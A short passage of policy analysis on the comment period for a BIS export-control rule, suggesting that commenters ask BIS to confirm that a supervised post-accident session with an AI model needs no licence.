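The comment period on BIS's November rule, open until 19 January 2027, is the nearest formal opportunity to ask for a change. Because the rule covers remote access and deleted the control on model weights, a commenter could ask BIS to confirm that a supervised session with a model after an accident needs no licence. BIS does not have to answer questions that its rule did not raise. If it did answer in the final rule, company lawyers could rely on that answer more safely than on the advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014.
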